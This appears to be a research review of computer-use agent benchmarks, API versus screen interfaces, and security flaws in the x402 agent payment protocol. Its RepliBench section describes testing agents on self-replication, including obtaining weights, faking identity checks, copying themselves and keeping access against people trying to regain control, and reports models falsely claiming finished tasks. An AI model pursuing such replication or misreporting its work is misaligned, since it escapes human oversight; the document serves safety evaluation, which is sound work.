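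On the short OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8 percent at its low reasoning setting, taking an average of 90 seconds per task. At a much higher setting, it scored 91.6 percent in 127 seconds and cost $0.71 per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched that score in about the same time for $0.11. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna cost about one cent but scored only 61.8 percent.

The longer tasks cost much more. Astra scored 75.0 percent on the OSWorld 2.0 sample, taking about 15 minutes and costing $7.39 per task on average. OpenAI's own estimate, from a simulation on a different subset, was roughly 40 minutes, so the time depends heavily on the set-up. Both times are well below the 1.6 hours a person typically needs, but the human figure assumes the task is completed, and Astra did not complete every task.

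That difference also affects the price. In the June tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and fully completed 20.6 percent of them, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per task, or nearly $200 per completed task. A user would also have to check which tasks had been completed. But costs have been falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* claims that the model beats Fable 5's best OSWorld 2.0 result at just over a third of the cost.

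An agent can take longer to finish a task when it reasons less. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took an average of 492 seconds per OSWorld task at its low reasoning setting and 268 seconds at medium, while its score rose from 33.6 percent at low to 57.6 percent at medium. Each step took between eight and nine seconds at both settings, but the model took an average of 56 steps per task at low and about 33 at medium. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations.

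Faster screenshots didn't help either. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returned a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, where standard tools take two or three seconds, but Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The usual delay had given applications time to respond. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window but received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, so it had to request another, which came 5.8 seconds later. Sending several actions at once did save time. When the researchers limited Astra to one action per reply, its score stayed at 91.6 percent but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

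### Money, identity and permission in the tests

The bank in the expense-claim task is an imitation, one of 31 websites that OSWorld 2.0's developers host themselves. Others include email and visa application sites. Hosting them avoids changing layouts, blocks against automated visitors, and account histories that nobody could recreate for the next agent. A fair comparison needs that control, but an agent using somebody's real account has to deal with all three problems. The benchmark would not reproduce the CAPTCHA that made MacStories' reviewer take over from ChatGPT.

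These tests involve no real money. An agent that submits the same payment twice may lose a few checkpoints, and the researchers can restore the machine for the next run, but they could not reverse a real stablecoin payment this way. Partial credit is also a poor measure of how well an agent handles payments. A report with one paragraph missing may still be useful, but an agent that sends a payment to the wrong address has lost the money, even if it got everything else right.

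Benchmark accounts typically exist before the agent starts, so it doesn't have to pass a know-your-customer check or persuade a bank that a purchase is genuine. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks require information or authorisation from a simulated user. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* runs, Qwen3.7-Plus both operated the computer and played this user. This setup can test whether an agent stops to ask, but it provides much less evidence about whether a real account holder would have understood the question or agreed.

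XLANG Lab and its collaborators added checks for harmful side effects to some tasks and found, for example, that an agent could complete the task of publishing a project but expose a secret API key in the process. Kodandaram and colleagues tested an agent on people's own computers, but some participants kept it away from banking, passwords and personal documents, so the 52.5 percent success rate covers only the tasks participants were willing to let it try.

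## 2025: RepliBench and the advantage of well-defined interfaces

In most computer-use benchmarks, the agent's accounts already exist when it starts, but in *RepliBench* the agent has to open one. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published the benchmark in April 2025. It tests agents on the separate skills that autonomous replication would require, including signing up with a cloud provider, sending bitcoin and passing an identity check.

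The agents were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and the institute said that models excel at tasks with well-defined interfaces. If that is right, an agent's success may depend as much on how a company designs its service as on the model. Later experiments partly support the institute's remark. Agents often do better through an API than through a web page, but some have done much worse with an incomplete set of commands than with the ordinary screen.

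### Four domains and 86 tasks

The team began with the outcome it was worried about, an agent spreading copies of itself across the internet, and worked backwards to the abilities this would require. Safety engineers use a similar method, called fault tree analysis, to work out how a machine could fail. The team grouped the abilities into four domains: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, getting a copy running on new machines, and keeping access to those machines while people tried to regain control.

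The team split these domains into 20 smaller abilities that it could test. Each ability became a task family, a set of related tasks that can include easier and harder variants. The abstract of *RepliBench* lists 86 tasks and five models. The text of the AI Security Institute's announcement lists 65 tasks and seven models, although the caption to its diagram also gives 86 tasks.

In one task family, the agent signs up for an AWS account and handles confirmation messages sent by email and text. Another task asks it to create a bitcoin wallet and send a payment, which goes a step beyond the 2023 wallet task that none of Kinniment and colleagues' agents completed. The identity-check task requires the agent to get an invented person past a simple know-your-customer system. The Recursive Replication family requires it to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the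 same.

The agents worked in isolated environments, and where possible the team replaced outside services, such as cloud providers and payment processors, with simulations. The simulations kept false applications away from real companies and gave more consistent replies than the human overseers of 2023, who improvised results. But a simulated provider makes only the checks its programmers included, while a real one may also check where a request came from or whether the same card has been used on other suspicious accounts.

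### What pass@10 measures

RepliBench scores agents by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

An agent that succeeds on 10 percent of single attempts has a pass@10 of about 65 percent. A success rate of only about 7 percent is enough for a pass@10 of 50 percent.

This is reasonable for an early warning, because a model that can do something once in fifteen tries may do it reliably a year later. But it is a poor guide to whether anyone should rely on the agent. The agent can retry a rejected request for a server, but it can't take back a bitcoin payment sent to the wrong address. A real provider might also block somebody after nine failed attempts to open an account.

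Retrying also depends on knowing which attempt worked. In a benchmark, a scoring program determines this, but an agent working alone has to find out for itself. The formula overstates the benefit of retrying if the attempts aren't independent. For example, an agent that misunderstands a task may get it wrong the same way ten times.

### Good at renting, bad at identity checks

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50 percent pass@10 on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of them in their hardest variants. According to the AI Security Institute, the models were strong at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing servers of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency transactions. The institute's announcement gives no separate scores for these skills, so it's hard to tell whether an agent that opened an AWS account once could do so again.

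The models failed completely at the identity check, often producing documents too crude to pass. The institute expected later models to do better, because image generators had improved since the tests. The tested models persuaded some simulated people to give them money, but the institute thought these models would have trouble using ordinary banks without a human helper.

The models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running. When an agent rents a server, the provider confirms that the rental went through, but a program that has to run for weeks can fail long after its setup seems complete, for instance when the machine restarts or the bill comes due.

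Some low scores may have come from reluctance to do the tasks. The institute saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, refuse after noticing that the environment was a simulation, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. A model that refuses in a test may still be able to do the task, and someone might be able to train away its reluctance.

The AI Security Institute later ran newer models on 11 of the 20 evaluations. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by the summer of 2025. These are success rates on a subset, so they can't be compared with the count of 15 families out of 20. The newer models still did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at running copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute considered them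 unlikely to replicate in real conditions and had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. These results are now more than a year old.

### What makes an interface well defined

The AI Security Institute did not define "well-defined interfaces" in its announcement, but it gave cloud providers' websites as an example, so the phrase can't mean only APIs. A workable definition is an interface with a limited set of documented actions, informative errors and a result that the agent can check. DigitalOcean's API fits this definition well because it takes a few named values and returns structured replies.

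An interface like this helps an agent make a request, but the agent still has to supply what the service requires. Submitting a photograph and a document to an identity check is easy, and the applicant gets a clear answer. The agents failed because they couldn't make convincing pictures, so a better interface would not have helped.

The features in the definition usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes. A limited set of actions rules out some mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, notes that what a click means depends on the window layout, the timing, passing notifications and settings the agent can't see. An API request for a $6 server means the same thing whatever is on the screen. If the agent misspells the machine size, the provider can reject the request, whereas a click slightly too high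 on a web form may buy a different server.

But this doesn't mean that fewer actions are always better. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave agents 255 tasks in older and newer releases of six desktop programs. The agents worked only through each program's programmatic interface, and the tasks, scaffold and checks stayed the same across releases. Agents did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs, with both models tested.

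The gain was largest in QGIS, a mapping program. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33 to 65 percent, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, while the program's toolbox grew from 272 operations to 440. One task was to colour a map by national income, using bands of equal width. On the old release, the agent had to build eleven bands one by one, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single operation that makes the bands from a chosen width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns. In this case, having an operation that matched the task mattered more than having fewer operations to choose from.

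An agent learns from documentation which operations exist and what inputs they take. The descriptions of QGIS's functions grew by an average of 20 percent between the same two releases, so some of the improvement may have come from better explanations. Wu and colleagues can't fully separate this effect from that of the new operations. A model may also have learned more about one release than another in training.

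Clear error reports help an agent correct its mistakes. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of agents on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure's programmatic interfaces returned precise codes and error logs, which agents sometimes used to fix a mistake on a later attempt. The web portal's error messages were often harder to interpret.

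Agents also need to tell whether an action worked, which seems to be particularly hard for them when they work through a screen. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) tested models with multiple-choice and yes/no questions about 292 applications. It found that they could identify what a control does, but struggled to perceive the state of the system and to verify that a task was complete. APIs can present the same problem if they let a program change a setting but give it no easy way to read the setting back.

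Wu and colleagues tried to fix this with software that builds new commands from a program's existing functions and pairs commands that change a setting with ones that read it. On a larger set of 368 tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on 72.3 percent with the basic new commands and 68.5 percent with the programs' own interfaces. Adding commands for whole goals raised the success rate to 74.5 percent. These gains are modest, but the basic commands also cut the text the model had to process by about 73 percent.

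### Twenty steps

An interface can help with a long job by making errors rarer or by making them easier to notice. Take 20 independent steps again, each with probability p of success. If the agent notices a share d of its errors and retries each of those steps once, its chance of finishing is

P = (p + (1 − p)dp)²⁰

| Success on each attempt at a step | Errors noticed and retried once | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
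|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 36% |
| 99% | None | 82% |
| 95% | Half | 59% |
| 95% | All | 95% |

In this example, noticing every error helps more than cutting the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. That is a strong argument for clear errors and checkable results, even when the model rarely makes mistakes.

Retrying can cause problems, though. If DigitalOcean creates a server but the reply gets lost, an agent that repeats the request will rent a second one. Before retrying, the agent should list the account's servers, which takes one more API request.

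A well-defined interface can also reduce the number of steps. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success at each step and no retries would finish a two-step job about 90 percent of the time and a 46-step job about 9 percent of the time. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) argues that clicking is unreliable because the agent has to combine many small actions whose meaning depends on the page. It cites CUGA, an IBM agent that succeeded on 61.7 percent of tasks in the WebArena benchmark but on only 35.4 percent of those involving several sites.

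### The same job by web page and by API

Yang and colleagues came close to testing the server job directly. They built four agents for Azure. One clicked through the web portal, one typed commands, and one wrote Python programs with Microsoft's software library (SDK). The fourth wrote infrastructure code, a file describing the desired servers that a tool converts into the necessary requests. The agents created servers, changed existing ones and looked up information about them. The researchers tried several prompts for each task and limited each attempt to create servers to 100 steps.

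| Interface | Creating servers | Changing servers | Monitoring servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3 steps | 80%, 1 step |
| Infrastructure code | 100%, 2 steps | 33%, 5 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
| Python library | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Web portal | 33%, 46 steps | 67%, 20 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

The web agent had trouble creating three servers on the same network because each extra server meant more pages and more chances to misclick. By contrast, a program can create three servers almost as easily as one.

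But the portal was best for monitoring. It displays information such as which resources depend on each other, so the agent could read the answer after two or three steps. Some information, including a dashboard of regional outages, was available only there. The portal also helped with making changes, because the agent using it could see the current settings, whereas the command-line agent had to query them.

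The comparison has a serious weakness. The web agent ran on GPT-4o, while the others ran on Azure Copilot, a system based on GPT-4 that Microsoft had tuned for Azure. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from this tuning. The study was also small, with three tasks for creating servers, three for changing them and five for monitoring.

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, set up four simulated online shops and had agents search for products, fill carts and check out through different interfaces. They tested the same four models with each interface. One agent browsed the shops' web pages, reading the accessibility tree instead of screenshots. Another used the shops' APIs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent find out which tools a service offers and call them.

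On cart and checkout tasks, the web agent had an average F1 score of 0.77 and the MCP agent 0.92. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the agent's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it found. Over all tasks, the web agent took 291 seconds on average, while the MCP agent took 62 and cost about half as much. The interface doesn't explain the whole difference, because the MCP agent also had a different search engine. On vague requests, such as finding a keyboard that suits a particular way of working, the web agent scored slightly higher, at 0.63 against 0.59.

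In comparisons on desktop software, however, agents using the screen have done better than agents using commands. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals, starting files and checks for both interfaces. Screen agents could only click, type and scroll. Command agents had to use a set of ready-made commands called CLI-Anything and could not write their own code to edit files. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1 percent of the tasks on screen but only 24.3 percent by command. The best command agent, running on the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2 percent.

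The main problem was that the commands didn't adequately cover the applications. They could satisfy only 37.6 percent of the benchmark's checks, and missing or faulty commands caused 75 of the 80 failed command runs that the researchers examined. After the researchers added commands to fill the gaps, success rose to 69.3 percent. They used the checks to decide what was missing, which an ordinary user could not have done, so this figure is an upper limit on what a good command set might achieve.

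An agent that uses commands must also supply details that a graphical program fills in by default. Some of these agents created the right object but gave it the wrong name because they had not been told which name the application would have used.

*MCPWorld* (2025) found a similar pattern. Its agent succeeded on 70.65 percent of tasks using the screen, 53.23 percent using only tool calls, and 75.12 percent when it could use both. From the easiest tasks to the hardest, however, success fell by about 55 percent for the screen agent and 23 percent for the tool agent, as one would expect if errors accumulate over long chains of clicks. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) cites an earlier study, *Beyond Browsing*, in which agents that could use both APIs and web pages beat browsing-only agents by over 24 percent on WebArena.

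These results are easier to reconcile given how companies build the software. Yang and colleagues note that a cloud provider's portal, command line and libraries all send requests to the same underlying API, so an agent working through the API can do nearly everything a customer can. Many desktop programs have no general-purpose command line unless someone adds one later, so an agent that is excellent at using commands can still fail because the one it needs doesn't exist.

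The AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 finance-related MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new servers increasingly let agents carry out transactions, such as transfers, instead of only reading data. The institute relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the tools worked.

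In the newest comparison, the gap has almost disappeared. For *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software that let agents move through three-dimensional scenes and mark objects in scans and videos. They tested the same models with the same operations, offered either on a screen or as text commands. Scores differed by less than four points on each of four sets of tasks, with the screen ahead on two sets and the commands ahead on the other two. Aggarwal and Welleck say the strongest agents now do about equally well either way, and they cite another 2026 benchmark, ApprenticeBench, as further evidence.

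Those tasks are very different from buying a server, and the screens were unusually orderly. The researchers designed the screens for the tasks, gave the agent written instructions and made sure each operation finished before the next began. The agent therefore had a well-defined graphical interface. This fits the AI Security Institute's remark more closely than a simple rule that APIs are better than screens, and it suggests that a commercial website could become easier for agents to use without offering an API. The comparison measured only scores, and the researchers expect efficiency to differ between APIs and screens.

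*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that developers today use structured requests where these can do the job and have suitable permissions, and use the screen elsewhere. For the server job, that would mean renting the machine through the API and perhaps opening the portal to see whether the region has an outage.

### Pop-ups and login checks

Most websites are less orderly than Aggarwal and Welleck's software. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine ordinary disturbances to OSWorld's 369 tasks. These included pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, an accidental click, a lost network connection and a login check, but no attacks on the agent, despite the paper's title.

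The best existing agent tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2 percent of the tasks without disturbances and averaged 18.1 percent across the nine disturbances. The paper's own average of 18.7 percent includes the undisturbed runs. Stray marks on the screen lowered the agent's score by less than a percentage point, but pop-ups lowered it to 10.3 percent and login checks to 10.5 percent.

The agent often failed to understand what had happened. It clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering the button it needed. It kept trying to continue when a login screen asked for a password it didn't have. If something else closed a window, the agent tended to assume it had done so itself.

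Sun and colleagues then trained the model further and added an "onlooker", a second agent that checks the environment before the task starts and summarises each change on the screen. By default, the onlooker runs on the same trained model. Their agent scored 21.5 percent with pop-ups and 20.2 percent with login checks, recovering much of the loss. The onlooker gives the agent some of the feedback that a good API would provide.

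All the models in these tests were weak by current standards. The best agents now complete most of OSWorld and may handle ordinary pop-ups easily. AgentHijack has no API version of its tasks, so its results can't show how much a programmatic interface would have helped. A pop-up can't block an API request, but a lost connection stops agents that use an API as well as those that use a screen. An expired login can also stop both, although an API would normally return an error that identifies the problem.

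### Simulated and familiar services

RepliBench's agents may have done well at renting servers because the simulated providers were easier to use than real ones. The AI Security Institute describes the tasks as simplified versions of real actions. Its simulations included email and text-message confirmation, but a real provider's website can change its layout, show a CAPTCHA or hold an order for review.

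The Azure results suggest how much the number of attempts could matter. Yang and colleagues' web agent succeeded only 33 percent of the time at creating servers through Microsoft's portal. If attempts were independent, it would still have about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten (its pass@10), so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with RepliBench's. But the agent failed repeatedly at the more complex jobs, and might not have completed them even once in ten attempts. It also ran on an older model than the best one in RepliBench.

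The models may also have been familiar with the services, since AWS and Bitcoin have a huge amount of public documentation and example code, much of which was probably in the training data. An agent may then do well because it remembers how to use a service, even if the interface is poor. Familiarity could also explain some of Azure Copilot's success with commands.

However, agents have done well with interfaces that their models can't have seen in training. Each of Steiner and colleagues' shops had its own function names and reply format, which the agent had to work out from the definitions. The MCP agents still beat the web agents at checkout. Wu and colleagues' software generated new commands, and agents did slightly better with those than with the programs' existing interfaces. Familiarity probably helps, but these results suggest that the design of an interface also has an effect.

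Giving agents new commands doesn't help if the commands are bad. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents using CLI-Anything, the command set from the desktop comparison, completed only 17.4 percent of the tasks. A better test of RepliBench's result would give agents an invented cloud provider with the same functions as AWS but different names, then remove its documentation, error messages and readable results one at a time.

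### Separate skills and the whole chain

According to the AI Security Institute, RepliBench can provide evidence that a model can't replicate itself. If replication needs all the abilities the benchmark tests and a model lacks one, the model probably can't do it. Passing every test would not show that a model can replicate itself, as the institute acknowledges, because each test starts from conditions that the researchers have prepared.

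In a real attempt, the agent would have to prepare those conditions itself. It would have to pay for the server through the account it had opened, and the server would have to be large enough for the weights it had obtained. Its credentials would have to last from one stage to the next, which was a problem for the agents of 2023. It would also have to avoid detection throughout. For example, a large data transfer that would go unnoticed on its own might draw attention after a suspicious sign-up.

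Scores on separate domains can also overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole chain. If an agent had a 60 percent chance of succeeding in each of the four domains, and the chances were independent, it would succeed in all four about 13 percent of the time. A high pass@10 makes the overall chance harder to judge, because the agent may get only one attempt at some stages. It can request a server many times, but a developer who catches it copying its weights is unlikely to let it try again.

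The claim about inability has a limit too, because it depends on the team having identified every route. An agent that can't pass an identity check might pay in cryptocurrency at a provider that doesn't require one. A person with a real passport and a bank account could also pass the check that every model failed. The abstract of *RepliBench* says that the ability to replicate could soon emerge through improvement in the remaining areas "or with human assistance".

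## 2025 and 2026: payment protocols built for agents

An agent that can send cryptocurrency, as some did in RepliBench, still needs a seller that accepts it and can tell which request the money is for. In May 2025, a month after the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that puts the price, the payment and the purchase into one ordinary web exchange. Google, OpenAI, Stripe and Visa have released their own payment or shopping protocols. A program can now easily pay a cent for a piece of data, though it is much harder to show that anybody wanted the data.

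### Why card checkouts suit agents badly

A card checkout is designed for a person who fills in a form, perhaps copies a code from a phone, and buys something that costs much more than the card fee. A computer-use agent can fill in the form, slowly and with some risk of error, but fraud checks may then stop it because automated purchases have long been a warning sign of stolen card numbers. Fraud systems now have to tell "good" bots from "bad" ones, as EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance* points out.

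For very small purchases, the card fee is a bigger obstacle than the form. With a fixed fee of around 30 cents, a seller who charged one cent for a weather forecast would lose about 29 cents on each sale. *Who Pays the Agent?*, Harvey's summary of research by the trading firm Keyrock, puts the cost of settling a stablecoin payment on the cheaper networks at $0.0001, or one percent of the one-cent price.

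Sellers of data can already avoid paying a card fee on every request. The customer opens an account, loads $20 by card and spends it over many requests. This works well for a business with a regular supplier, but an agent may need one forecast from a site it will never use again, and would have to open an account and obtain an API key to get it.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarises a report by Visa and the data firm Artemis, distinguishes two kinds of agent purchase. Cards suit purchases such as booking a flight for somebody, where the payment resembles ordinary online shopping. Visa expects stablecoins to work better than cards when one program pays another for an API request, which usually costs well under a dollar.

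### A one-cent purchase, message by message

Web servers answer each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. According to Visa, engineers set aside code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997 for a time when people would routinely pay for content online. The code went almost unused until the x402 protocol.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, use the example of an agent buying weather data for 0.01 USDC on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The exchange goes like this:

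1. The agent asks the weather server for the data, as it would ask for any web page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the currency, the blockchain, the seller's address and an expiry time.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that address. The authorisation includes a nonce, a number that the blockchain will accept only once.
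4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server sends the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature and the payer's balance. This is verification, and no money has moved yet.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, waits for confirmation and reports the result.
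7. The server sends the weather data.

All this takes seconds, and the agent never opens an account with the seller. In simplified form, what the wallet signs is

σ = Sign(seller, amount, nonce, expiry)

The unit for USDC payments is a millionth of a dollar, so the amount here is 10,000. The signature is valid only for these four values, so the facilitator can't raise the price or send the money to itself.

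The facilitator can, however, falsely tell the server that a payment has gone through, and a server that relies on this will release its data without being paid. A cautious seller can check the transfer on the public ledger instead of relying on the facilitator. The agent has to trust the seller, because x402 does not force sellers to deliver after being paid.

Both sides also depend on a few companies. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, found that three facilitators handled 71 percent of x402 volume, and that one operator relayed payments for 195 of the 263 active merchants on Base. A fault at that operator could affect most of those merchants at once. Harvey reports that 98.6 percent of x402 payments settled in USDC, so nearly all of them rely on Circle, which issues it.

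### Mandates and card-based designs

In the basic x402 exchange, the seller learns that a wallet has signed, but not who controls the wallet or what that person told the agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, is meant to supply this information. Harvey describes AP2 as an authorisation layer in which users delegate spending power to agents through cryptographic mandates.

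A mandate is a signed statement of what the user allows the agent to buy. For the server job, a useful one would identify the user and the agent, name DigitalOcean as the seller, describe one virtual server, and set a maximum price and an expiry date. The signature lets the seller or a payment company confirm that nobody has altered these terms since the user agreed to them.

A user who is present at checkout can sign the exact order, but if the user is asleep, the agent has to judge whether a particular offer meets conditions the user signed beforehand. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) describes it as an open question how banks can establish trust when the user isn't there at the moment of payment.

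Visa, by contrast, extended its existing card network to issue tokenised credentials for agents, according to Harvey. Each credential stands in for the card number, and the network can restrict or cancel it without replacing the card. The agent can use it to pay merchants that already take cards, and the bank that issued the card already knows the customer.

OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol handle checkout at shops. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, resembles x402 in that an agent pays within an automated web exchange. But MPP supports cards and bank payments as well as stablecoins, according to Forrester's *B2B Will Be The Proving Ground For Agentic Payments*. Visa now sells merchants a single connection to several such protocols, including its own Trusted Agent Protocol (451 Research, 2026).

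These protocols compete only in part. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), notes from a meeting that the law firm sponsored, places x402, AP2, ACP and MPP at different layers of a payment. A purchase could use an AP2 mandate to record the user's permission and x402 to move the money, and Google has already built x402 into AP2. The split between cards and stablecoins isn't firm either. According to Financial IT's *Nevermined Unlocks Autonomous Agent Card Payments With x402* (2026), a company called Nevermined announced a pilot in April 2026 in which agents pay by Visa card through x402, within limits that the cardholder sets.

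Combining two protocols may create problems that neither has alone. Ling and colleagues call the security of such combinations essentially unexplored. Researchers have studied x402 by itself much more closely.

### Delivering before the money arrives

In the weather purchase, the facilitator can verify a payment within milliseconds, but settlement has to wait for the blockchain. A seller that wants to reply quickly may send the data as soon as verification succeeds. Three security studies from 2026 examine what can go wrong before the payment settles.

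A server that keeps no record of the payments it has accepted may answer several simultaneous requests that all carry the same signed payment. Each request passes verification because the signature is genuine and the money is still in the wallet. The blockchain then rejects all but one of the transfers because they share a nonce, but by then the server has already sent the data.

In *Exploiting the Two-Phase Gap in the x402 Protocol for Autonomous AI Payments*, a poster at the NDSS security conference, Hwang and Choi tested seven public services from the outside. Five correctly delivered once per payment, but the other two delivered repeatedly. Ling and colleagues ran a similar test with Coinbase's own facilitator and real money, using a merchant they had set up themselves so nobody else could lose anything. Li and colleagues tested a service on a test network, a copy of a blockchain where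 the coins have no value.

| Test | Requests sharing one payment | Deliveries | Settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Choi, five services | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Hwang and Choi, demonstration site | 10 | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Hwang and Choi, blockchain data service | 10 | 2 to 10 | 1 |
| Ling and colleagues, Coinbase's facilitator | 20 | 2, in 6% of rounds | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, test-network service | 1,000 | 248, in the strongest round | 1 |

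The most striking figure, 248, is probably the least informative about ordinary commerce, because it comes from the best of several rounds on a network where a seller has little reason to be careful. The price was a tenth of a cent, so with real coins the seller would have lost about 25 cents. Ling and colleagues' result, in which the fault appeared in three of 50 rounds, is closer to normal use. The fault could still be expensive for a seller whose data costs a lot to produce.

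It is hard to know how often this happens, accidentally or deliberately, because the ledger shows one normal payment in each case. Ling and colleagues found a failure rate of only about 0.02 percent and no duplicate nonces on the blockchain. But they cite a bug report in which four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of settlement.

A payment can also disappear after delivery. Blockchains occasionally discard their most recent blocks in favour of a competing version, which cancels the transfers in them. Li and colleagues modelled the chance that a payment with k confirmations disappears as

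P = pᵏ

for k of at least 1, where p is the chance that the newest block is discarded. With no confirmations the chance is simply p. They report that up to 5.18 percent of deliveries went unpaid when the seller didn't wait, but they had assumed a p of 5 percent, so the result mostly restates the assumption. They saw no such reversal on the test network. The model is more useful for showing what waiting buys. At the same p, three confirmations reduce the chance to about 1 in 8,000, for a median wait of six seconds. Twelve confirmations take about 25 seconds, which is a long time to wait for a one-cent forecast.

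The seller loses in these cases, but the payer can lose too, because anyone can submit the kind of authorisation that x402's basic scheme requires. Li and colleagues showed on the test network that if an outsider who has seen the authorisation settles it first, the seller's facilitator finds the nonce already used and the server refuses the request. The signature fixes the recipient, so the money still goes to the seller and the outsider gains nothing directly, but the agent has paid without receiving the data. According to Ling and colleagues, the standard behind these transfers warns about this and recommends another form of authorisation.

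### Payments for the wrong thing

The signed message includes the seller and the amount but not what the agent is buying. If a shop sells two reports at the same price, a payment for one may unlock the other. Ling and colleagues used a payment for one item to get another in all 100 attempts against a merchant in a controlled test, and none of Coinbase's four official software libraries properly checked for this. Of 868 sites in Coinbase's public catalogue, 38 percent offered several items at the same price.

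The seller still receives the right amount, but this matters when price isn't the only condition of sale, for example if the second report is sold out or available only to certain customers.

Other losses come from ordinary web caching. Many sites keep copies of recent replies on intermediate servers so that the next visitor gets them faster. Li and colleagues found that one widely used caching program, when set to store copies, gave paid content to all 1,000 visitors who hadn't paid. When the seller's server marked the reply as private, no visitor got the content without paying.

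Services whose price depends on usage are more exposed. An agent that buys text from an AI model doesn't know in advance how long the answer will be. Under an x402 extension called "upto", it therefore signs a maximum, and the seller later collects the actual cost. Verification checks that some money is available but doesn't reserve it. Ling and colleagues sent 50 requests at once, with an allowance of one cent, to a live AI service run by the company Thirdweb. The service answered all 50, producing about 4.7 cents' worth of output, but only four payments settled, for a total of about a tenth of a cent. Few sellers offer this scheme so far; the researchers found 39 listings from eight merchants.

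They also found a pricing problem that better software can't remove. Many AI models do hidden reasoning before they answer, and the seller has to pay for it, but some sellers charge only for the visible text. Suppose an answer of a given length can cost the seller anything from C_min to C_max, and the seller must set one price P for it. A customer whose answer was cheap to produce pays P/C_min times its cost. A customer who provokes the most expensive reasoning gets something that cost C_max/P times what they paid. Multiply the two and the price cancels out:

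(P/C_min) × (C_max/P) = C_max/C_min

Lowering the factor by which a seller overcharges honest customers raises the factor by which it undercharges customers who inflate costs. If the most expensive answer costs nine times as much as the cheapest, the best compromise charges honest customers three times the cost of their answers and recovers only a third of the cost from the others. In general, at least one factor is as large as √(C_max/C_min), where C_max and C_min are the highest and lowest costs of an answer. Ling and colleagues estimate that customers could inflate costs by factors of 35 to 3,213 across ten models, but the hidden reasoning part of those estimates comes from earlier research, not direct measurement. A seller can avoid this trade-off by also charging for the reasoning.

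### Proposed repairs

The three studies largely agree on how to prevent duplicate deliveries. The server or facilitator should mark a payment as used before delivering anything, in a single operation that two simultaneous requests can't both complete. In March 2026, x402's developers added a partial version of this for the Solana blockchain, which keeps each in-progress payment on record for 120 seconds.

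To stop a payment for one item from unlocking another, Ling and colleagues would have the wallet sign a fingerprint of the whole request as well:

σ = Sign(seller, amount, nonce, expiry, H(request))

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short value that changes if the text does. Li and colleagues would also include the facilitator's identity, so that nobody else could settle the payment. Sellers can't make these changes alone, because every wallet and server has to agree on what the signature covers.

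Sellers can choose on their own to settle payment before delivering. Li and colleagues found that Coinbase's main library already does this, though it waits for only one confirmation. When the price isn't known in advance, a blockchain contract could hold the maximum and refund what the customer didn't use, but this would add fees and delay.

Ling and colleagues built a set of defences for sellers that included payment tracking and regular settlement during long answers. No attack succeeded in 500 attempts, and the defences added about 28 milliseconds to a one-second request. The true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent (3/n for no successes in n attempts). They left the item-swapping flaw out of the test because only a change to the signed message fixes it.

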